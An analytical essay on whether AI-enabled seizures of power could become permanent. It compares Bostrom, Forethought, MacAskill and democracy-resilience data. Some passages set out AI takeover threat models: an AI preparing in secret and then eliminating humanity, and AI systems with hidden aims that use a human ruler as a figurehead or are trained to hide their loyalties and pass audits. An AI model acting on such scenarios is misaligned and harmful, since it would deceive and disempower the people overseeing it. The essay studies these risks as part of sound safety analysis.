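A central power strong enough to decide which values survive would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

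A singleton does not have to be a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that enough people follow and enforce on everyone else. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and international institutions.

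In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how one AI project could create a singleton by getting far enough ahead of everyone else. It would need a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Some writers treat the future as settled once somebody gains and uses such an advantage.

### From a lead to permanent rule

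That conclusion depends on five separate claims:

1. One project gets far ahead of its rivals.
2. It uses its lead against them.
3. It becomes the only authority in the world.
4. It can stop anyone from removing it.
5. It stays in power forever, under the same ruler.

Bostrom argues at length that one project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to seize power. In one hypothetical example, a project has a six-month lead over its nearest rival. Its AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. It therefore reaches superintelligence three months before the rival's AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Bostrom then covers the step from this lead to permanent control in a single sentence, which says that the leader could disable the competing projects and establish a singleton.

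He also argues that the leader would probably use its advantage. This isn't obvious, because the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency. Stalin rejected it because he expected other countries to outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

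Bostrom lists several reasons why people might hold back from seizing power. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable harm. Plotters also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can take power from the other 40, then 35 of those 60 can take it from the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 can take it from the last 15.

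These reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI less. It might be willing to gamble, and if it were a single agent, it would have no fellow plotters to fear. A human ruler with loyal AI systems might not need fellow plotters either, but he could still be cautious. But a large enough lead would make conquest less risky and less destructive for anyone. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anybody, and thinks a first strike would be much more tempting in that case.

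Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a scenario for the arrival of superintelligence, compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. It concludes that whoever had superintelligence first would have a strong incentive to use it, perhaps to change another country's government without bloodshed.

By Bostrom's definition, a leader with a decisive advantage would win if it were determined to. If it did everything possible to dominate the world and failed, its advantage was not decisive. But such an advantage may be hard to recognise beforehand. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) online reading group discussion of this chapter, readers disagreed about whether the United States had one in 1945. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing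 much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

The 2005 definition of a singleton also includes the ability to prevent every threat to its supremacy, so singletons are secure by definition. If somebody conquered the world and rebels overthrew him 60 years later, his government would not have been a singleton, at least by the end. No rebellion could therefore count against the claim that singletons are secure, but evidence can help to answer whether a particular conqueror would create one. *Superintelligence* defines the word more loosely, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the global level, and its definition doesn't mention threats. Someone who starts from that definition needs a separate reason to think the agency would be secure.

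Bostrom argues for permanence in two sentences of the 2005 note. He writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. This is a claim about what technology might do, and it doesn't follow from the definition of a singleton, since an agency that can defeat every threat today might be unable to in a century. The claim also doesn't imply that any particular ruler would stay in power, because a democratic world republic could last forever and still change its president every four years.

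The takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* has four phases: researchers build an AI that can improve itself, it becomes superintelligent, it prepares in secret, and it acts openly. None of these phases is about keeping power. The open phase might begin with a strike that kills all humans and destroys any machines that could resist, and the AI would then need no further phase to deal with living rivals. A human ruler who wanted subjects would still have potential opponents among them.

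### How the frameworks compare

Other accounts claim more strongly that seizing power would make it permanent. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe the "dominance doctrine". On this view, the first actor to develop superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to stop all other AI programmes by force or threats. They write that this would make the winner's dominance permanent.

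The footnote to that sentence gives only Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which describes what permanent dominance might look like but is not evidence that stopping rival programmes would produce it. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a state that won the race could remain internally stable.

Some of the people they quote also make weaker claims, which don't depend on one person ruling the world, let alone forever. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that democracies may be able to turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and not interfere in their affairs.

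Frameworks that treat the phases separately tend to explain one of them well and leave the others to somebody else.

| | Seizure | Consolidation | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Explains it by a lead in AI | Supplies much of it by definition | Suggests it briefly, if security technology allows |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Assume it | Assume it | Explain it |
| Forethought's report on coups | Explains it in detail | Explains part of it, such as replacing allies and strikers | Mentions it briefly |
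| MacAskill | Mostly assumes it | Mostly assumes it | Explains it, but allows for a ruler who changes course |
| Amadori and colleagues, on the dominance doctrine | Explain it by a lead in AI | Assert it against other states, but doubt it at home | Assert it |
| Astral Codex Ten, on AI 2027 | Explains why a leader would act | Outside the argument about incentives | Outside the argument about incentives |
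| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Not needed on its gradual route | Asks why correction would fail | Requires a separate argument |

The report on coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar gives only one bullet point to the claim that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely. That is reasonable in a report about seizure, but Forethought's detailed scenarios of robots surrounding the White House don't add support for the claim. *AGI and Lock-in* and MacAskill's essay put more emphasis on lock-in than on seizure.

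People could also lose control permanently without anyone seizing it, a process often called gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides it into stages: people hand important decisions to AI systems, their influence slowly weakens, and eventually they have no realistic way to restore it. Handing over decisions does not by itself mean people have reached the last stage, because they might still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that could revise the arrangement.

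This gradual route shows that a theory of permanent power doesn't have to begin with a seizure. If AI systems slowly took over a government's work, the public might lose control without a coup or any obvious day on which it happened, and someone looking only for a decisive victory would miss the change.

### Counting the same risk twice

Running the phases together can distort estimates of risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists mechanisms that concentrate power and mechanisms that lock in values as separate challenges. This makes sense, since either can occur without the other. But suppose a forecaster gives extreme concentration of power a 6% chance and value lock-in a 5% chance, and adds them to get 11%. If there is a 3% chance of both, for example because a dictator takes power and then fixes his values, the chance of at least one is

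6% + 5% − 3% = 8%

Confusion about what counts as a decisive advantage can cause larger errors. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* first describes it as the ability to dominate the world completely. It then notes that dominating the world may be much harder than being able to destroy it, and may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. If the term includes safety from future attacks, some of the permanence that Bostrom had to argue for is true by definition.

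Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody gains enough power to defeat every present rival, and a 20% chance that such a person could also withstand every future one. The chance of permanent dominance is then 2%. A reader who mistakes the 10% for the chance of permanent dominance overstates the danger fivefold. If a reader instead thinks the 2% covers only present rivals, they might multiply it by 20% again and get 0.4%, which is five times too low. Either mistake can happen because "decisive strategic advantage" can refer to power over present rivals or to permanent dominance.

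### Neglecting reversal

In the reading group, one participant suggested the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men defeated large empires in both Mexico and Peru. Others objected that European diseases and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish win. Even if the example is a good one, Spain's early advantage over the Aztecs did not protect it from its own commanders later. Spanish rule in Mexico ended in 1821, 300 years after the Aztec capital fell, when Agustín de Iturbide, a royalist officer sent to fight the rebels, joined them instead.

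*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes disasters by whether humanity could recover from them. It classes AI-enabled authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe, from which recovery is generally possible. It classes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody could remove as an existential risk, which is more serious. A theory that treats every seizure of power as permanent leaves out recoverable regimes, the only kind that has ever existed. People who accept such a theory might see no point in preparing to resist or outlast a regime.

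The belief that a seizure of power would be final can also make war more likely. Astral Codex Ten argues that if Russia learned America would have nuclear weapons the following year, it would have to either surrender or try something desperate to destroy the programme. How desperate a state becomes depends partly on how long it expects to be at the winner's mercy.

Suppose a state could stop a rival's AI project by sabotaging it, but this would start a war that did the state 40 units of harm, while each year under the rival's domination would do it 2 units. If the state expects domination to last 15 years, submitting means 30 units of harm, so it does not attack. If it expects domination to last a century, submitting means 200 units, and war looks much better. A government that wrongly believed its rival's victory would be permanent might therefore start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

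### Treating coups as evidence of permanence

We can learn little about permanent rule from records of coups because they cover too short a period. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, so their 227 successful coups confirm only about 4.4 years of rule in total.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives a rough idea of how much evidence researchers would need. If comparable regimes have ruled for a combined total of n years and none has fallen, one can be about 95% confident that the yearly chance of a fall is below

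3 / n

A regime with a 0.07% risk of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. To be 95% confident that AI-backed regimes had a risk that low, researchers would have to observe about 4,300 years of rule without a single fall. They could do this by watching 430 regimes for ten years each, but only by assuming that the risk of falling is no higher in year 900 than in year 9.

Nobody will have that evidence when it matters, so any case for permanence has to rest on how AI would remove each threat to a ruler. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that evidence for one step in a chain does not automatically support the other steps. For example, a demonstration that an AI system could take over an army's robots would be good evidence about seizing power, but it would be evidence about permanence only if it also showed something about who could take the robots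 back.

The same mistake can make permanent rule seem too unlikely. The rarity of coups in stable democracies is evidence that a seizure of power is unlikely, but it is little evidence of how long an AI-backed dictator would last after a successful coup.

### When permanence is a conclusion

Someone who thinks that seizing power settles the future may have considered consolidation and entrenchment and concluded that a large enough lead would ensure both.

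In his 2005 note, Bostrom lists what limits the damage when a single state goes bad. More successful states can overtake it, and others can invade or intervene. Some of its people can leave. Foreign technology and science may reach it, and flourishing societies elsewhere can inspire reform or revolution. None of these protections would work against a bad singleton, because no independent states would be left to provide them.

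A leader might also become harder to challenge over time. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect that once AI can do most AI research, progress will compound and the leader's advantage over everyone else can only grow. A ruler who could also stop other AI programmes would be in an even stronger position. His risk of losing power in any given year could then keep falling, as it must for his rule to be permanent.

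How fast it falls matters. Suppose a ruler has a 5% chance of losing power in the first year after his victory, and the chance falls by a fifth every year. The yearly chances then add up to

0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25

however long he rules, and his chance of never losing power is about 78%. Suppose instead that the hazard falls more slowly, from 5% in the first year to a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on. The sum then grows without limit, so he is certain to lose power eventually. Yet it grows so slowly that he still has almost an even chance of lasting a million years, and his subjects would hardly care about the difference.

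Bostrom explains how one project might come to dominate the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the rest of the argument by explaining how a dominant institution could then survive its leaders' deaths, drift in its values, and rebellion. Someone who accepts both accounts has a real argument that victory would lead to permanent rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows that some stages may occur together, and that an outcome may become irreversible during a catastrophe rather than after it. The phases may therefore overlap in time, though each still needs its own argument.

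The two arguments don't fully match. Bostrom's winner has an advantage over rival projects and states, while Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument requires an institution whose AI systems reliably share its goals. A ruler could have that advantage without such AI systems. His AI might be able to defeat every foreign army before anyone knew how to keep its goals stable for centuries, or it might have hidden aims and remove him from power. He might also be content to win and never try to make his rule permanent.

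If a ruler's lead over other countries were large enough, he could spend decades testing his AI systems and correcting their faults. But a larger lead would not stop an engineer at home from changing the machines' instructions. It might make the engineer more dangerous, because no foreign power could defeat the machines he controlled.

The claim that seizing power settles the future is therefore most convincing for an AI system that seized power for itself, eliminated humanity and could preserve its own goals. It is less convincing for a human ruler, who must rely on machines that may not share his aims. It is weakest for a group that wins together, since Bostrom's own example of the hundred conspirators suggests that its members could keep removing one another after defeating everyone else.

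## Whether advanced AI could merge the three phases

Past rulers needed different people for each phase. Soldiers took the capital, police and party officials dealt with remaining rivals, and heirs, priests or judges carried on the founder's aims after he died. If one AI workforce could do all of these jobs, seizing power might no longer be a separate step from securing and entrenching it.

The claim that AI would merge the three phases can mean two things. One is that the phases would happen at the same time, so that taking power would also defeat every living rival and secure the ruler against future ones. The other is that the phases would still happen in sequence, but seizing power would make the other two almost certain to succeed. Similarly, a chess player with a forced win in ten moves will win if she plays correctly, but she still has to make the moves and could blunder.

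Either kind of merger would make consolidation and entrenchment almost certain. But if the phases only follow one another, there is still a period when the ruler could fail.

### One workforce for every task

Advanced AI might merge the three phases because one system could do the work of all of them. Human helpers have limited skills and eventually die, but a loyal AI system with the abilities that Forethought assumes could plan the coup, replace the officers who helped with it and watch for new plots. A stored copy could still answer questions about the ruler's wishes centuries later. Making one such system loyal might be very hard, but each extra copy would then need only more computing power, so the ruler would have one big problem to solve instead of three.

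Rapid progress could also deliver the necessary technologies close together in time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. In their simple model, a thousandfold increase in research effort is enough for a century of progress in a decade. They raise this to ten thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but project at least a ten-billion-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

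That projection extends recent trends very far, and a billion extra researchers may achieve little if they are all waiting for the same experiment. But a much smaller acceleration would still help a ruler. Suppose that at today's pace of research, the technology for seizing a state would arrive 50 years before the technology for making rule permanent. A ruler with a 7% chance of losing power each year would have less than a 3% chance of lasting that long. If research went ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to five years and his chance would rise to about 70%.

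Securing power faster makes a ruler safer only if the dangers to him don't speed up too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and new technology, both of which AGI would accelerate. If AI cut the time he needed from 50 years to five but also made every danger ten times as frequent, he would face as much danger as before.

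Some threats to a ruler would probably speed up much more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. While a legislature spent six months passing a law, the world would change as much as it now does in five years. Rival AI systems would not be limited to human speed. Acceleration would therefore help the ruler most against officers, voters and courts, and least against another country with advanced AI. He would also have trouble keeping up unless he left most decisions to his AI systems.

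The technologies might not arrive together either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that advance through reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress in fields that depend on long experiments, such as drug development. Someone plotting to seize power might therefore have excellent hacking tools years before there are treatments to stop ageing.

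### What could keep the phases apart

A coup might require machines that stay loyal for a week. Consolidating power requires them to stay loyal for years while rivals try to subvert them, and entrenching it requires them to stay loyal through centuries of updates and unforeseen situations. Developers could have good evidence of short-term loyalty long before they had any evidence of long-term loyalty. They could run fast AI systems through a simulated century in much less time, but this would reveal only the problems they had thought to simulate.

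The faster a plotter moved from seizing power to making it permanent, the less evidence he would have about the AI he was relying on. In an online discussion of Forethought's report on coups, one participant argued that anyone attempting a takeover would probably make AI much more dangerous in the process. He might train it to hide its loyalties and pass audits, deploy it without proper safeguards, and carry out plans he didn't fully understand.

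Robots also take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect humans to help build the first capable ones, so growth would start fairly gradually. New power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years, although Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. In one of their examples, the stock of automated factories could double every two years if they all built new factories, but a quarter make other goods, so doubling takes about two and a half years. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take more than 16 years, and the ruler would depend on human labour for much of that time.

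He might be able to shorten the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that industrial output could eventually double within months. By their rough figures, a billion humanoid robots would weigh about as much as all the cars the world makes in a year, so a state that converted its car factories would have a head start. But the robots would have to improve a lot first. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026), which covers Stanford's AI Index, reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real-world tasks.

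Even if a ruler had all the robots he needed at home, foreign states could keep the three phases from merging. A much weaker state could still deter him if a few of its nuclear weapons, such as missiles on submarines, were likely to survive his attack. To remove that threat, he would have to find the submarines, intercept the missiles or disable the systems that control them, and a successful coup would not show that he could do any of these.

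Nuclear weapons could also protect a ruler. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill points out that a single country could lock in its institutions indefinitely if it kept a stable share of world power. A ruler with nuclear weapons might therefore make his rule permanent at home without defeating other states.

### Whether a national coup would end the international race

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what would happen abroad after an AI-enabled coup. One suggested that a takeover by a human might prevent a worse takeover by AI, because it would end the competition that pushes developers to take risks. Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, agreed that the risk of an AI takeover would be much lower after a coup. A coup would end the race within the country, though not necessarily the race between countries. It would also be some evidence that the AI systems were obedient,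 since they were capable of taking over a country and had handed it to the person who gave the orders.

Another participant expected reckless competition between countries to continue. AI systems with their own aims might also keep a human leader in place while he was useful and remove him later. Finnveden replied that AI would already have to be very capable for the coup to succeed. If the country also had a big lead, it would probably soon be able to end the international race, and a leader who had overthrown his own government would probably be willing to try. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is very tight.

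He also recognised that a leader might wrongly believe he was in charge while AI systems used him because a human ruler was convenient for international politics. The leader would then hold office after the coup, but the AI systems would hold the power and could consolidate and entrench it for themselves.

By current estimates, the AI race between the United States and China is fairly close. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Caixin Global puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%.

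The leading companies' models are also close in capability. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 154, 152 and 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with overlapping margins of error. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

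The size of a gap depends partly on how researchers measure it. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so a follower's new model rarely gets exactly the same score as one of the leader's earlier models. If a follower's June model scored between the leader's January and April models, the follower could be five months behind or two. A company could also keep a much better model to itself. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its dangers, and a company planning a coup would have a stronger reason for secrecy.

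A country that leads in models may not lead in everything a ruler would need. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would accept models one to two years behind America's for about a decade while it caught up in making chips, and seek an advantage by applying AI more widely. Someone who seized power in the United States might therefore have better models than China but fewer robots.

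Yet seven months could be long enough if progress became much faster. If the leading country began to progress ten times faster seven months before its rival sped up at all, it would make nearly six years of progress at today's pace in that time. MacAskill, like Karnofsky, thinks that even a small lead could soon become decisive. But the leader would have only those seven months, or less if the rival stole its models. A plotter who spent some of that time taking over his own country would have even less time to disarm the rival.

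### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler who can't do everything at once might still succeed in stages. In MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, rulers use each secure period to secure a longer one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had already argued that an institution could become more stable gradually. Its founders could spread out the cost, develop the technology as they went, and put off deciding exactly which values to fix.

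If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, the total length of n periods is

10 × (2^n − 1) years

and if the ruler has a 5% chance of losing power in each period, his chance of surviving all n is 0.95^n. The table compares this with a risk that starts at 5% and halves each time.

| Periods survived | Total years | Chance if the risk stays at 5% | Chance if the risk halves each time |
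|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 42% | 90% |
| 31 | 21 billion | 20% | 90% |

If the risk of losing power stays at 5% in each period, the ruler has about a 60% chance of staying in power for 10,000 years and a 42% chance of staying for 1.3 million. He is still certain to lose power eventually, because his chance of surviving every period tends to zero as the number of periods grows. If the risk halves each period, his chance of never losing power is about 90%.

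As with yearly risks, rule can be permanent only if the risks in all the periods add up to a finite total. A risk that starts at 5% and halves each period adds up to 10%, while the total for a constant 5% risk grows without limit.

Halving the risk from each period to the next would be extremely hard. The twentieth period would last about five million years, and the ruler's risk of losing power in it would have to be about one in ten million. A flaw that added 0.1 percentage points to the risk in every period would make his eventual fall certain, but it would lower his chance of lasting 1.3 million years by less than two percentage points.

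The risk in each period matters much more than how quickly the periods lengthen. Raising the risk in every period from 5% to 20% would cut the ruler's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 60% to 11%. If the risk stayed at 5% but each period were only 50% longer than the last, his chance would still be 44%.

MacAskill's example starts with a world government, which has no foreign enemies. The first decade could be much riskier for a ruler who controls only one country. If he had a 50% chance of surviving the first ten years and a 5% risk of losing power in every later period, his chance of lasting 10,000 years would be under a third.

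These figures also assume that each secure period lets the ruler secure a longer one. Stalin ruled for more than 20 years after defeating his colleagues, but the Soviet state outlived him by only 38 years. MacAskill would reply, fairly, that Stalin didn't have AGI, but that means secure rule alone is not enough. The necessary technology must also arrive while the ruler is still in power and reduce his risks faster than new ones appear.

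If the process works, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology to make rule permanent. MacAskill thinks lock-in escape velocity is probably already achievable, since AGI may arrive within years or decades. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that values might not become locked in at any sharply defined moment. Escape velocity therefore supports the view that later phases could follow almost inevitably from a secure start, but not that they would happen at the same time.

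### Building the machinery before the seizure

The phases could also come in a different order. A lawful government might build the means of permanent control for good reasons, and someone could seize them later. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to make new catastrophes possible, such as attacks with widely available biological weapons, and to spread persuasive new ideologies that upset the balance of power. Mass surveillance could help a government prevent some of these dangers and would also help it stay in power.

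Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a similar reason. If AGI made wars and political upheavals much more frequent, leaders might have to make society far more stable just to live out their natural lifespans. They might create a central authority to enforce international agreements and have essential AI systems checked continuously. They would then have done much of the work that stability requires, so making their institutions last much longer might take little extra effort.

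A democracy might automate its police after a biological attack, its tax office to save money and its army to keep up with a rival. Each decision could be lawful and popular. If all these systems obeyed whoever held the highest office, a later president who cancelled elections could take power, disable his rivals and gain the means to rule indefinitely on the same day. This is the most plausible way for all three phases to coincide, because the slow work of building robots and testing their loyalty would already be finished.

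A small yearly risk of someone seizing the system would become serious if the system lasted. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one seizure in a century would be about 39%.

The same machinery could instead prevent a seizure. Police and military machines that enforced a constitution would refuse to help a president who cancelled elections, and the surveillance system could expose the plot. Much would depend on whether the machines obeyed the law over the president, whether one office could command them all, and who could change their instructions.

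Existing dictatorships already hold power, so they don't need to seize it. In Frantz and colleagues' data, dictatorships have a 3.7% chance of collapsing each year. At that rate, one in power today has roughly an even chance of lasting until 2045. MacAskill cites a forecast from the website Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. A dictator whose regime lasts that long could use AGI to entrench power that he or his predecessors took by ordinary means.

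### Observations that would favour merger or separation

How far the leading country is ahead of its rivals in AI may be the easiest evidence to follow. If AI began to do most AI research and that lead grew from months to years, a national coup would be more likely to lead quickly to world domination. If rivals instead stayed only a few months behind, the new ruler would probably still have to deal with them separately. Researchers would need to estimate how capable companies' unreleased models are, since comparisons of released models could miss a sudden jump.

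Robots that could build, power and repair one another without human help would also make the three phases more likely to merge. A long delay between software that can attack computer networks and robots that can do physical work would tend to keep the phases separate, because someone could seize power with the software and still need people to keep it. The most informative test would be whether a factory could run for a year with no human workers and replace its own broken machines.

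Evidence that AI systems would stay loyal would have to cover many generations. Developers could have a model train its successor, repeat this twenty times while skilled attackers tried to change the models' goals, and then check whether the last version still obeyed the original instructions. Repeated success would make it more plausible that the systems used in a coup could also preserve a ruler's goals. If the goals drifted after a few generations, the ruler would still need a way to keep later systems loyal after taking power.

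The order in which governments automate would matter too. If one system controlled a country's weapons, police and ministries, and a single office could change its instructions, whoever seized that office could control all of them at once. AI proven to reliably find nuclear submarines or disable missiles would remove one of the main barriers between controlling a country and controlling the world.

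Tests of current models provide much less evidence about whether the three phases could merge than about seizure. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible because a plotter would need fewer people to cause targeted disruption. A small group might use such a model to shut down a capital's communications for a day, but it would still need people or machines to govern the country afterwards.

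## Which phase offers the best chance of prevention or reversal

People can try to stop permanent rule before anyone seizes power, during the seizure, while the new ruler secures his position against rivals, or before he makes his rule last indefinitely. As he gains control, fewer people can stop him, but those who can are usually more likely to see the danger, and they may accept sacrifices that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier.

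| | Who can still act | How visible the danger is | What action costs | What waiting loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before seizure** | Legislatures, courts, developers, officers, voters | Low, since it looks like ordinary purchasing or product design | Slower, dearer AI and less secrecy | Little each month, but rules are harder to add once the systems are in use |
| **During seizure** | Soldiers, officials, strikers, courts | High in a coup, low in a gradual takeover | Lives, and perhaps a civil war | A great deal within days |
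| **During consolidation** | The ruler's allies, workers he still needs, foreign states | High, though rivals may hide their plans | Prison or death for those who fail, perhaps a foreign war | More with each purge and each job automated |
| **Before entrenchment** | The ruler, whoever can update his machines, any strong foreign state | Low, since the decisive change may be in software | Great risks for a small chance of success | Possibly every later chance |

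Halving a ruler's chance of success in any phase halves his chance of ruling forever, so the best phase to target is the one where a given effort reduces that chance most. Prevention has the clear advantage of sparing people the dictatorship altogether, whereas stopping a ruler just before entrenchment might free only the grandchildren of the people he conquered.

### How often democracies stop a decline

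*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) studies democratic resilience in two stages. The first is whether a democracy avoids a serious decline, and the second is whether a democracy already in decline recovers before it becomes an autocracy. The paper uses yearly scores from 0 to 1 for how democratic each country was between 1900 and 2019. To count as serious, a decline had to start with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and reach at least 0.10 in total.

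Serious declines in democracy were rare, but they usually ended in its breakdown. There were 96 in 4,374 country-years of democratic government with no decline already under way, or about 2.2% a year. Of the 84 that had ended by December 2019, only 19 (23%) stopped before democracy broke down.

Together these figures imply that about 1.7% of healthy democracies entered a fatal decline each year. A reform that prevented half of all declines would halve that figure. To achieve the same result at the second stage, democracies would have to stop 61% of declines instead of 23%, though this doesn't prove that prevention is easier.

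The long-run average may also make democracies look safer than they now are. Of the 96 declines, 59 began after 1992, although the number of democratic years at risk was similar before and after that date.

Boese and colleagues found that countries whose courts could restrain the government were less likely to begin a democratic decline and more likely to survive one. Mali's Constitutional Court, for example, annulled a badly flawed parliamentary election in 1997 and ordered a new one, and the country became more democratic until a military coup in 2012. Strong legislatures made no clear difference at either stage. Richer countries were less likely to begin a decline, and countries with democratic neighbours were more likely to survive one, but neither factor helped at the other stage.

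These are correlations, and the number of declines is small. Leaders who want more power often attack the courts early, so weak courts may be a sign that a takeover is succeeding as much as a cause of its success. To reduce this problem, Boese and colleagues compared each year's outcome with the strength of the courts a year earlier. But some declines last much longer than a year, so the courts may already have been under attack when their strength was measured.

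Courts also depend on other people's cooperation, because a ruling stops a president only if officials and police obey the judge instead of him. AI loyal to the president would make such rulings useless, while AI that obeyed final court judgments could make them more effective than they are today. The historical record therefore supports deciding, before the government depends on AI, what that AI should do when a court and a president disagree.

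### How often democracies recover

Many democracies that break down return within a few years, which Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg call a U-turn. In a 2025 policy brief for V-Dem, the research institute that produced the scores Boese and colleagues used, they report that 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 ended in a U-turn. Since 1994, democracy has returned in 54% of the cases where it broke down.

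Broader counts give similar figures. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022, or 48% of all declines. Nord (2025) later counted 102 turnarounds in 198 declines, or 52%, through 2023. But these counts include autocracies that became harsher and then less harsh. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) reports that 36 of the 68 turnarounds that restored a country's earlier level of democracy began and ended in countries that were not democracies.

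Acting quickly seems to matter a great deal. Successful recoveries began on average about five years after the decline started. Nord and Lindberg report in the V-Dem brief that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its earlier level after a decline that lasted more than ten years. They recommend acting within one electoral cycle.

Part of this pattern comes from how researchers define a turnaround. Nord and colleagues count a recovery only if it comes soon after the decline and is partly a reaction to it. They exclude Ghana, which began to democratise in 1992, because the link to Jerry Rawlings's coup of December 1981 had become too weak. Weak rulers also tend to fall first, so the rulers who last ten years might have been hard to remove from the start. The data give good evidence that early recovery is common, but weaker evidence that delay itself makes recovery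 impossible.

Recoveries often don't last. Bianchi and colleagues found that about 82% of the countries that returned to democracy before 1994 remained democracies for at least five years. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have lasted that long, and both ceased to be democracies in the sixth year. Outgoing rulers leave loyal officials and repressive laws behind. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal, which the Law and Justice party had filled with its supporters, obstructed reforms after the party lost power in 2023. New leaders may also find their predecessors' powers useful. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, won office in 2021 promising to restore democracy, but his government later prevented opposition parties from organising.

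The pattern continues in V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which lists 18 countries that are becoming more democratic. Ten of them are making U-turns, including all three that joined the list in 2025. The report gives Zambia as an example of how fragile U-turns can be.

This instability is bad for democracy, but it also makes permanent rule harder. A ruler who loses office for three years has failed to entrench himself, even if another autocrat soon replaces the democrats who removed him. With AI, though, an ousted ruler might leave behind a surveillance system and an obedient robot army. If his elected successor kept them, the next person to seize power would already have most of what they needed to keep it.

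Nearly all of these recoveries depended on human cooperation that AI might replace. Clean elections helped in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023, and they required people to count the votes honestly. Opposition parties formed coalitions, and crowds protested in front of police who might have refused to shoot. The recovery rate of about one half is therefore a poor guide to the chances of recovery under a ruler whose machines count the votes and provide security. It is more relevant to the next few years, when rulers will still need people for most of this work.

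### Coups that collapsed within days

Some coups have failed because people refused to work for the new government. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace (2010) gives three frequently cited examples: Germany in 1920, Algeria and France in 1961, and the Soviet Union in 1991.

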